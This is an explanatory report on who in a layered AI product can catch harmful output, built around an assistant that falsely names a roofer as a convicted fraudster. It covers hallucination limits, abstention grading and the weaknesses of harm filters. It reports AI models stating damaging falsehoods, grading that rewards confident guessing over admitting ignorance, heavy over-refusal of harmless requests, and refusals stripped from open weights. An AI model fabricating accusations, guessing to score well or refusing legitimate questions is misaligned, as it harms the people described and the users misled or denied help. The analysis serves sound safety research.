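# Who should catch harmful output in a layered AI product: model developers, API providers and integrators

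## The companies in a layered AI product and what each can see

Many of the AI assistants on shopping sites, in banking apps and in search boxes are built by several companies. One company trains a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how to write replies to text. Another runs the model on its servers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. A third builds a product on the model, and a fourth may put that product on its website under its own name. If the product then tells a customer that an honest tradesman is a convicted fraudster, each of the four companies had some chance to stop the statement, but probably none of them saw everything needed to recognise it as false. Courts have begun to rule on such products, but deciding who should catch harmful output first requires knowing who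 can notice it.

The *base-model developer* trains the general model. The *API provider*, often the developer but sometimes a cloud host, runs the model and sells access to it. The *integrator* builds a product by adding instructions, documents and an interface, and the *deployer* offers the product to the public under its own name. One business can be both integrator and deployer. The *user* types the question. The output can also be about someone who has no contract with any of these companies and may not know that the product exists. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) places a similar "recipient" at the end of the chain, who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it.

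Other writers use these words differently, which causes confusion. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, the developer of the base model is a "model provider", the company that builds a narrower application is a "system provider", and anyone who uses a system under their own authority is a "deployer". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts the model.

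Real supply chains are also more complicated than a row of four firms. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model developers, searched public documents month by month from November 2022, and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. Many hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Far fewer organisations supply the underlying models. Almost all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a fault in one model can appear in many products whose makers don't know of each other.

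### One question to a business directory

Suppose a business directory that lists tradespeople by town buys an assistant for its pages from a software vendor. The vendor uses a model that another company developed and accesses it through a cloud host. The directory is the deployer, the vendor is the integrator, and the cloud host is the API provider.

A homeowner on the page of a roofing firm types, "Is this firm trustworthy?" The assistant searches the web and replies that the firm has good reviews but that its owner was convicted of fraud in 2019. The conviction is real. It belongs to the owner of a different roofing firm, with nearly the same name, two counties away. The request passed through these stages, and a check could have sat at each of them:

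1. Long before the question, the developer trained the model. *Training* affects how readily the model states a conviction as fact and how readily it admits that it can't tell two firms apart. A change here reaches every product built on the model.
2. The homeowner's question went from the directory's page to the vendor's software, which ran a web search and picked four pages. One was a news report about the other roofer. The vendor could have excluded some sources, or required the address on the page to match the listing.
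3. The software joined its standing instructions, the four pages and the question into one long text and sent it to the host. An *input filter* can score that text before the model processes it. This one held a polite question and some ordinary web pages.
4. The model produced its answer. An *output filter* can score the answer before it leaves the host, and the vendor can run another when it arrives.
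5. With the answer and the four pages both in hand, the vendor could have run a *claim check*, a program that splits a text into single claims and tests each against evidence. The claim that mattered was that this owner, and no other, has a conviction.
6. *Human review* could come next. Nobody will pay an employee to read every reply while a homeowner waits, but the vendor or the directory can hold back answers that mention crimes, or read a sample the next day.
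7. The homeowner read the answer and hired someone else. Weeks later a neighbour told the roofer, who sent the directory a *complaint*. That is too late for the lost job, though it may prevent the next one.

Several companies may have written the standing instructions in the third step. The developer can set its own, the vendor adds more, and the directory may have asked for a confident tone. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes this stack, in which the developer's instructions take precedence over those of the companies downstream, which take precedence over the user's. Most of the parties see only the part they wrote, and the user sees none of it. All six commercial models tested in the paper produced more biased descriptions when a person's demographic group was described in the hidden instructions instead of the user's message. One company's instruction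 can therefore change an answer in a way that another company cannot trace.

### What each company can see and change

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, take a customer-service chatbot with much the same structure as the directory's assistant. Each company sees and controls the components it manages, they argue, and typically no company can observe all of them and how they interact. For the directory, with a cloud host separate from the developer, the division looks roughly like this:

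| | Base-model developer | API provider (cloud host) | Integrator (vendor) | Deployer (directory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | No | Only data it adds itself | No |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Yes | Holds a copy | No, unless the developer has released them | No |
| Instructions | Its own | Those in each request | Its own and the directory's | Its own, and whatever the vendor shows it |
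| Retrieved documents | No | As text inside the request | Yes, with web address and date | Usually only the links on the page |
| Final text | No | The model's answer, before the vendor edits it | Yes | Yes, as it appears on the site |
| Complaints | Only if someone forwards them | Only if someone forwards them | From the directory | Yes, usually first |
| Can change | Training, weights, guidance to customers | Filters, terms of access, customers' accounts | Instructions, sources, claim check, wording | Whether to offer the feature, warnings, complaint route, removal |

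Bedrock is the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models. The developer delivers its model, and Amazon copies it into accounts that the developer cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers therefore have no access to the service's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. The developer of the directory's model would not know that the roofer had been mentioned, or that the directory existed. If the vendor had bought access directly from the developer, the developer would fill both left-hand columns.

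An API provider's software handles every request, so it can always run an automatic filter. The provider's staff can review an answer later only if the provider has kept it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs, but they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. If a roofer complains in the sixth week, the provider may have nothing left to examine. The vendor's own records, if it kept any, would then be the only account of which four pages went into the answer.

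Providers have recently moved in different directions on data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. For the Fable models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps the text and may have people review it, and AWS's *Data retention* states that the content does not go to the model's developer. OpenAI took the opposite approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests and passes OpenAI staff only the type and severity of a risk, never the text. All of these arrangements are meant to detect misuse, such as an attacker probing a model's safeguards. In the roofer's case, the homeowner asked a fair question and the vendor ran an ordinary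 search. Neither was misuse, so there is little reason to expect such monitoring to flag the answer.

The companies' knowledge is divided in the same way as their access. As Reed and colleagues observe, developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them, while the companies that adapt a model know the setting where harm occurs but are often smaller and less technically capable. The directory, for example, knows roofers but may not know how often a language model merges two people with similar names. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that an update to the base model can also introduce new errors into a finished product without the deployer's knowledge, and that the deployer may be unable to reverse the update.

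Complaints must go the other way, from the directory up to whoever can fix the fault. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, argued early on that companies at the bottom of a chain need a working route for reporting problems to the supplier best able to fix them. Hopkins and colleagues warn that without one, people who suffer harm may go from one support desk to the next while each company blames another. The roofer is in a worse position than an unhappy customer because he has no account with any of the firms and no transcript of the conversation.

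### Harm in the words and harm in the facts

Anyone in the chain can recognise some kinds of harmful text from the words alone, such as threats, sexual descriptions of children and recipes for nerve gas. A *category filter*, a classifier that scores text for kinds of harm like these, needs only the text, so it can work at the host as well as at the vendor.

The sentence about the roofer, "The owner was convicted of fraud in 2019", is different because the same words can be true on one firm's page and false on another's. This is *claim-level harm*, which comes from a particular statement being false. Finding it takes evidence from outside the sentence. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a category filter that other companies can download and run, has a category for defamation, which it defines as responses "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Meta warns that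 judging this category may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where defamation is a serious concern. The definition covers a false statement about the roofer but not one about his limited company, which is what the homeowner asked about.

Defamation is the legal name for much of this harm. EFF's *Defamation* gives its usual elements in the United States, taken from a standard summary of American law. Someone must make a false statement of fact that damages another's reputation and communicate it to at least one third party, such as a single homeowner. The communication must have no special legal protection, and the person making it must be at least careless. The statement must also either cause a particular kind of loss or belong to a class for which the law requires no proof of loss. A remark that the roofer's website looks dated would not qualify,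 because it is an opinion.

The fault that a defamation claimant must prove varies by country, and within a country by who the claimant is. In the United States, according to the Digital Media Law Project, a private citizen must show negligence, and a public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In England and Wales, a claimant generally need not prove carelessness but must show serious harm to reputation, which for a trading company means serious financial loss. The publisher has a defence if it shows that the statement was substantially true. Germany also has criminal offences of insult, defamation and intentional defamation.

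Where the law requires fault, a classifier cannot determine it from the text, because whether the vendor was careless depends on what it knew and what it could have found out with the pages it had.

### Four measures of a check

Whether a check is any good depends on four numbers, which are easiest to learn from a real case. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, gave language models 3,263 German tweets and had them pick out those that amounted to criminal insult or defamation. Scaled to 1,000 tweets, and rounded, their best set-up comes out as follows:

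- The *base rate* is how common the harmful item is among everything checked: 130 of the 1,000 tweets were criminal, or 13%.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the check catches. The model caught 96 of the 130, or 74%, and missed 34.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful. The model flagged 216 tweets, and 96 of those flags were right, a little under 45%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the check wrongly flags. Of the 870 harmless tweets it flagged 120, or about 14%.

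Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models are suited to sorting posts for a human reader but should not moderate on their own. Even this assessment may overstate how well the models would handle the directory's problem. The correct labels came from six yes-or-no questions about only the text of each tweet, so the models had to recognise an accusation that looked unlawful but did not have to find out whether it was true.

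People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, and the difference matters more when harm is rare. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 of the directory's answers contain a false accusation, and the vendor installs a check with the same recall and false-positive rate as the one above. It would catch about 7 of the 10, but it would also flag about 137 of the 990 harmless answers. Precision would fall from nearly 45% to about 5%, so an employee would have to read about twenty flagged answers to find one that contained a false accusation. If the vendor instead blocked every flagged answer, about one in seven harmless answers would never reach the person who asked.

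## What the base-model developer can prevent in training

In the directory example, 10 of every 1,000 answers contained a false accusation, and the vendor's check had to find them. The base-model developer can lower that number in training, before any check runs. How far depends on why models make false statements about people.

### Facts that appear only once

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Without searching the web, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title for his doctoral dissertation. Kalai is a published computer scientist, so there is presumably far more text about him than about a small-town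 roofer.

The trouble starts in *pretraining*, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Large models rarely make mistakes with things that follow rules, such as spelling. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or trade, so a model that never read the date can't know it. The model has still learned that sentences about birthdays usually contain a date, so it supplies one. Criminal records are much the same, since nobody can infer from a roofer's name whether he has one.

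Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to prove a lower limit on these errors. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once in the pile. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further notices will be about people who have not appeared at all. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors come from people whose birthdays the model never saw, while a birthday that appears many times, such as Einstein's, causes no difficulty.

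The full result has some correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. A birthday allows 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. With a billion examples, the third subtracts about another half, so together they lower 20% to roughly 19%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a high probability and how often those statements occur in the training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would escape the limit because its δ would be large, but it would be useless as an imitation of human writing. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

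The result is weaker for accusations than for birthdays, because a question like "Was the owner convicted of fraud?" has only one wrong answer. If every question were like that, m would be 1, the second term would be 2, and the formula would set no limit. The result is stronger for the details of an invented court case, such as the year, the charge and the sentence, where there are many ways to be wrong. For questions with two options and no "I don't know", Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can't make fewer errors than the best classifier of its type would make in telling right answers from wrong ones.

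The proofs also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this work grew from an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as any statement that the source documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. If a newspaper had wrongly printed that the roofer was a fraudster, a model trained on the newspaper could repeat the story, and harm the roofer just as much, without hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors than their limit suggests, partly because models copy the mistakes in their training data.

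Developers can't reliably prevent hallucinations just by training the model on more facts. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that further training on new information can reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them. Developers also have good reasons to remove personal information from training text, as OpenAI does. This protects privacy but probably leaves more questions about private people that the model can answer only by guessing, so the developer has to teach it when not to answer.

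### Making "I don't know" worth saying

*Abstention* means that a model says it doesn't know instead of guessing. The limit on errors applies to models fresh from pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that every system must hallucinate. A program that used only a fixed set of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. In *post-training*, the second stage, the developer can move a model some way towards abstention by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. The model's confidence is a useful signal for when to abstain. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, although the match was worse afterwards.

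According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, "I don't know" earned some credit but could still score lower than a passable answer that contained a hallucination. Developers want high scores on these tests, so they have a reason to produce models that guess.

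Their remedy is to tell the model, in the question itself, how confident it must be. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p−t)/(1−t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points and the expected score is 10p − 9:

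| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability that a news report about a convicted fraudster refers to the roofer on the page. Ordinary grading favours stating the conviction, but grading with a confidence threshold of 0.9 favours leaving it out.

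Someone still has to choose t. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and its users. If a developer trained a model to respect whatever threshold its instructions contained, the directory's vendor, which knows the application, could set 0.5 for opening hours and 0.99 (a penalty of 99 points) for anything about crime. Kalai and colleagues call a model's ability to respect a stated threshold "behavioral calibration" and leave open whether current models have it. They propose the rule for grading models and do not train one with it.

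Some evidence suggests that developers can change how often a model abstains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, a reduction in errors of almost two-thirds. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from training the model to abstain.

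Even the more cautious model would do badly under the proposed rule. With t = 0.5, where an error loses one point, it would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. With t = 0.9, the scores would be −212 and −651. A program that always answered "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0. OpenAI did not grade the test this way, and either model might have abstained more if its instructions had mentioned a penalty. Still, a model that gets more than half of its attempted answers wrong is a poor source for a statement about someone's criminal record.

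### Tests on questions about people

SimpleQA covers general knowledge. OpenAI also built PersonQA, a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and used it to measure models' accuracy and how often they hallucinated. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported 2025 hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for its successor o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini.

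OpenAI's newer reasoning model, o3, did twice as badly on PersonQA as the one before it. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* relays OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct ones and more false ones. The company did not fully understand the cause. A user may sometimes find the extra correct claims worth the extra false ones, but the person whom a false claim describes gains nothing from correct claims about other people. PersonQA may understate the problem for someone like the roofer, because it relies on publicly available facts and there may be hardly any about him.

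These models are now well out of date, and OpenAI's recent reports measure factual errors differently. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, then checked whether the new model made any error in the same situation and whether it repeated the reported one. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on this kind of test. Neither card's hallucination section gives a separate figure for questions about people.

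The progress is real, but the test depends on users noticing mistakes. The homeowner believed the answer about the roofer and hired someone else, so he had no reason to flag it. The roofer would have noticed the mistake at once, but he was not in the conversation. False statements about obscure people are therefore likely to be rare among flagged conversations even if they are common in use. OpenAI's July card also includes a simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which avoids this problem. The simulation predicted a 10% fall in "concealed uncertainty" compared with GPT-5.5. OpenAI judged the overall rate of fabricated facts to be very low, but warned that the model it used to label them had lower precision in that category.

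Other developers have made progress on abstention in general. In March 2026 The Decoder reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 had set a record on AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes up an answer instead of abstaining, with a non-hallucination rate of 78%. Grok 4.20 trailed the major laboratories' latest models in overall performance, so a vendor can't assume that the most capable model abstains most reliably.

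Testing a model on private people is harder because the tester has to know the truth about them. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided this problem by testing 29 models on his own biography, because he could recognise any false statement about his life even if no public source contradicted it. To estimate an error rate for private individuals, a developer would need many people to check statements about themselves, including some people with almost no public record.

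### A defamation test on an open model

The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for defamation. Apertus is a family of open models led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, and version 1.5 has models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Before release, the team considered the case of a user who looks up a real private person and receives damaging information that is partly wrong. They used a two-stage prompt to test whether the models would treat an invented lawsuit as real. They also checked whether the models would write a biography accurate enough to identify someone but wrong about that person's life.

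The team tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. It included Serbian, written in Cyrillic, as a language with relatively little training data. Results varied considerably between languages and names. The models refused in the vast majority of cases. Otherwise, they added disclaimers or produced text that a reader could not reasonably connect to a real person. They almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. The team considered these results better than those of other commonly used open models and did not block the release.

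This is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues give no counts. "Vast majority" could describe 9 prompts out of 10 or 900 out of 1,000, and a reader can't calculate an error rate for any language. The Serbian exception deserves more than a brief mention because in Serbian the models were also less reliable at warning users about harmful health advice and refused fewer requests about weapons. This may be partly because the team's instruction-following data concentrate on a few dozen languages. A business that tested its assistant only in English could easily miss the problem.

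It is also unclear whether a model refuses because it can't support a claim or because it refuses almost anything that looks sensitive. The defamation test, as Xu and colleagues describe it, did not include harmless questions about the same people, which could have separated the two explanations. Other results in the report make the second explanation plausible. On a set of requests that look harmful but are mostly benign, the smaller model's refusal rate rose steeply, from 3.6% after the first stage of post-training to 81.5% in the released version. The larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat the figures as a trend rather than a rate of mistaken refusals.

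The models' factual answers show a similar pattern. When asked about things the testers had made up, the smaller model abstained 87.1% of the time, up from 27.0% in version 1.0, and the larger one improved from 61.5% to 87.9%. But on short questions about real things, the smaller model still gave false answers 71.5% of the time, almost unchanged from 71.9%, and the larger one got worse, from 54.0% to 59.6%. Training had taught the models to recognise invented names much better than gaps in their knowledge of real ones. The roofer is real, so questions about him belong to the second group.

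A better signal may be available inside the model. Researchers working with the smaller Apertus model trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect hallucinations. After technical corrections, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A developer could try to use such a signal to teach the model to abstain when it is uncertain, rather than to avoid whole subjects. Reducing hallucinations in short answers without adding needless refusals is an unsolved problem, according to Xu and colleagues.

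### What the developer cannot settle in advance

Even excellent training in abstention might not have prevented the false answer about the roofer. Retrieval can reduce errors, but this one came from a genuine news report that retrieval supplied and the developer never saw. A model given that report could have high confidence in its answer and still be wrong about which roofer the report described.

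Kalai and colleagues exclude from their analysis a related kind of error, where the correct answer depends on something outside the text the model receives, for example when a user asks about phones and means landlines. Similarly, the homeowner's "this firm" refers to one listing with one address. If the vendor's software doesn't pass on that address, the developer can't train the model to compare it with the address in the news report, only to notice that it is missing.

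The developer of an open model has even less control. Xu and colleagues warn that anyone with the weights can remove refusals through further training, so they also tested versions of Apertus with refusals removed for several kinds of deliberate misuse, but not for defamation. A vendor that adapts the model to answer more directly might unintentionally weaken its caution about private people, and the developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

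Training a model to refuse every question about a private person would have protected the roofer from this answer, but it would also keep homeowners from finding out about his reviews or whether he is properly insured, which are sensible things to check before hiring him. The developer would also need a way to recognise private people, and names alone are unreliable because a roofer may share one with a politician. Developers can improve the trade-off between caution and usefulness, at least in other areas. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was safer with harmful requests than its predecessors and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

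Besides answering in full or refusing, a model can handle uncertainty by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question, as Kalai and colleagues mention. In the directory's case, a well-trained model could have summarised the roofer's good reviews, left out the conviction, and asked the homeowner which town the firm was in.

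## Harm filters run by the API provider

When training hasn't prevented a bad answer, the API provider has the next chance to stop it, by running a category filter on the text before it reaches the vendor's software. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that takes roughly 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough for a provider to check every answer it serves. Whether that helps the roofer depends on what the filter's score measures.

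### From text to a decision

Meta's Llama Guard models are a good example because Meta publishes their input template and reply format. Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify text instead of chatting. Software gives it a prompt containing a written policy, which lists harm categories, and the conversation so far. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* then instructs it to assess only the last turn, which here is the assistant's answer. It replies "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories the answer violates.

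According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, developers can use the probability of the first token (a word or piece of a word) in that one-word verdict as a score for "unsafe" and then set a threshold. An answer that scores 0.3 passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.2. The operator can block an answer that fails or deliver it with a label. The operator can also rewrite the policy, because it is part of the prompt. The original *Llama Guard* (2023) performed close to OpenAI's own moderation service on OpenAI's test data, using categories it was given only as a description in its prompt.

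Other filters score each category separately. The classifier from da Cruz Filho and colleagues has seven categories, each with a threshold of 0.5 that an operator can change without retraining. A children's website could lower only the threshold for sexual content.

A score for how likely a text is to be harmful doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, though many people would find the second worse. The Gemini API described there, through which Google sells access to its models, blocks text based on probability alone. For Google's cloud customers, the default method described in *Safety and content filters* uses both probability and severity.

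The operator must also choose when to run the filter. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filters that classify a finished answer from those that classify each token as it appears. Checking only the finished answer means the user waits longer. A token-by-token filter can interrupt sooner, but it has to score "The owner was convicted of fraud" before the model adds "according to a report about a different firm".

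### The defamation category

The defamation category comes from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks. Its first list of hazards, in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), had 13 categories. The benchmark tested seven of them, and MLCommons left the other six, including defamation, for later. Version 1.0, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate*, tests for defamation with 1,000 prompts in the official set and another 1,000 in the practice set.

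Like Llama Guard's defamation category, version 1.0 of the MLCommons standard rules out answers that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. The standard also defines acceptable answers. An answer may damage a living person's reputation if it "appears to be true", and it may contain damaging falsehoods about fictional characters or people who died at least 25 years ago. Neither definition covers damaging falsehoods about someone who died ten years ago.

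The roofer is alive, but his case is difficult too. The claim about his conviction is false, as anyone could verify by comparing the addresses, but it looks true because it is specific and a real newspaper report seems to support it. A rater who didn't look anything up would probably label it acceptable, especially since raters are instructed to treat truly ambiguous content as benign. Ghosh and colleagues used the majority vote of three raters to train the models that grade answers for the benchmark. If none of the three checks a claim, the label is based only on how the claim looks.

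*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) audits the definitions in 17 lists of harm categories, including Llama Guard's, and codes whether each category depends on the output, someone's intent or the user's state. It codes Llama Guard's defamation category as dependent on the output, along with violent crime and erotica. That fits the definition, which is about responses, but it groups defamation, which depends on whether a claim is true, with harms that are visible in the text.

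### Why the wording cannot settle the truth

Suppose "The owner was convicted of fraud in 2019" appears in 40 of the directory's 1,000 answers, each about a different firm. It is true of 30 owners and false of 10. A filter that receives only this sentence gives it the same score every time, so it must flag all 40 or none. Flagging none would miss all 10 false accusations, while flagging all 40 would give a precision of 25%, the share of these accusations that are false.

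Real accusations vary in their wording, so a stricter or looser threshold would flag some and pass others. That doesn't help if the wording is unrelated to the truth. On average, the results would be:

| Accusations flagged | False ones caught (of 10) | True ones flagged (of 30) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 100% | 25% |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 25% |

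Let q(x) be the share of statements with wording x that are false. The filter's precision is the average of q(x) over the statements it flags. Precision can rise only if the filter flags wordings that are false more often than others, and it can never exceed the highest q(x). This limit applies to any program that receives only the text, however large the program or its training set.

Blocking all 40 answers would protect the ten innocent roofers but hide 30 real convictions from homeowners about to pay a deposit.

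The limit is looser for famous people. A filter built on a language model has learned some facts in training, so it may give a high score to a claim that a well-known politician is a convicted murderer if nothing in its training supports the claim. Meta warns that Llama Guard 4's judgments depend on its training data, which may include nothing about a small-town roofer. The filter could also receive more than the answer, since Llama Guard's template has room for the earlier conversation and the vendor's request includes the four web pages. But comparing an answer with its sources is a claim checker's job, and a claim checker, too, would need the address on the directory's listing.

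### Measured results for defamation

At first sight, Meta's figures from 2024 contradict all this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) measured how much Llama Guard 3 reduced the share of violating answers from Meta's largest model at the time, on English prompts. These are some of the categories:

| Change compared with no filter | Filter on input | Filter on output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | −86% | −100% | −100% |
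| Sexual content | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Hate | −36% | −82% | −91% |
| Violent crimes | −67% | −53% | −80% |
| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% |
| Child sexual exploitation | −53% | −47% | −59% |
| *Refusals of harmless requests, all categories* | +95% | +25% | +102% |

Filtering worked better for defamation than for most categories, and the output filter removed every defamation violation. But the table gives no counts, and its percentages seem to come from very few violations. A fall of 86% would match six out of seven, and 53%, 47% and 59% would match nine, eight and ten out of 17. Each change in violations that Meta lists, including those for categories omitted here, could have come from 17 or fewer violating answers. If the defamation result is based on seven violations, it is weak evidence that the filter would catch all of the next hundred.

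The input filter removed 86% of the defamation violations, even though it reads only the request and can't have detected a false statement in an answer. This suggests that most of the prompts openly asked for something defamatory, such as an invented scandal about a named person. A filter can recognise that kind of request from its wording, but the homeowner's question, "Is this firm trustworthy?", contains no such wording.

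In 2024 Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of harmful English answers and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. The false-positive rate was 17.6% for conversations that used tools such as web search, as the directory's assistant does. Llama Guard 3 did much worse on a newer test. Meta's page for Llama Guard 4 gives the new model a recall of 69% and a false-positive rate of 11% on English text, and lists these as improvements of 4 and 3 percentage points over Llama Guard 3, which therefore scored 65% and 14%. A vendor that chose Llama Guard 3 for its 2024 score would have had a poor idea of how it performs on other material. The Llama Guard 4 figures are averages over 13 categories, with no separate figure for defamation.

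Abdelnasser and colleagues report defamation separately for filters applied to Arabic answers. Of the 43 answers that people had judged unsafe in this category, Qwen3Guard caught 81.4%, Llama Guard 4 caught 16.3% and PolyGuard caught 2.3%, a single answer. All three did worse on defamation than on harmful answers overall, where they caught 89.0%, 23.4% and 6.7%. The choice of filter affected the catch rate far more than the category did. Llama Guard 4's poor result may be partly due to the language, since Meta does not list Arabic among the languages it supports.

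Even Qwen3Guard's 81.4% doesn't measure how well it detects falsehood. The prompts behind these answers were all harmful requests. Some came from another dataset's "Politically Sensitive Topics", which the researchers decided corresponded to defamation, and they wrote 100 more with the help of GPT-5.6 because they had too few. The benchmark repeats each request in several dialects, but it doesn't include the same accusation against both a guilty person and an innocent one, as a test of falsehood would need to. The researchers dropped another category, specialised advice, because automatic filters can't reliably judge whether a disclaimer makes an answer acceptable, and the same reasoning could have justified dropping defamation.

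The work of da Cruz Filho and colleagues hints that filters may detect attacks instead. They merged defamation with hate speech into one category because both are attacks on an identifiable target. On prompts in this category, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.513, compared with 0.775 for physical harm. F1 combines precision and recall, and the best possible score is 1. The sentence about the roofer contains no insult or hostile language, so a filter that detects attacks would probably miss it.

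Filters can also flag harmless text because of its subject. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on harmless legal material linked to the DC Bar, the lawyers' association in Washington. Llama Guard 4 flagged 59% of it, while one moderation service flagged 4%. Some other filters flagged none, but a filter that never flags anything would get the same result. A vendor whose product discusses convictions, lawsuits and unpaid debts should probably test a filter on the product's own harmless answers before letting it block anything.

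Performance also falls on ordinary traffic. On a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, the first Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a newer system that consults a written policy when it judges a text. The paper reports a recall of 0.59 on ToxicChat as a strong result, which means the system missed about four in ten of the items that human raters had marked as harmful.

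Some of those misses may be the raters' mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another filter, reviewed 1,420 cases in which that filter disagreed with English benchmarks. It judged that 77% of the filter's apparent misses were harmless texts, such as obvious exaggeration, that had been mislabelled as harmful. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling errors. The developers had an interest in finding their own model right, but 77% is high enough to make small differences between filters hard to trust. Raters could see most of these harms in the text. Labels for defamation are unlikely to be better, because the rater would also have to know the facts.

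### What providers switch on

Two large API providers chose opposite defaults for their harm filters, and neither default includes defamation. A vendor therefore can't assume that its provider already filters everything. The table also includes Llama Guard for comparison.

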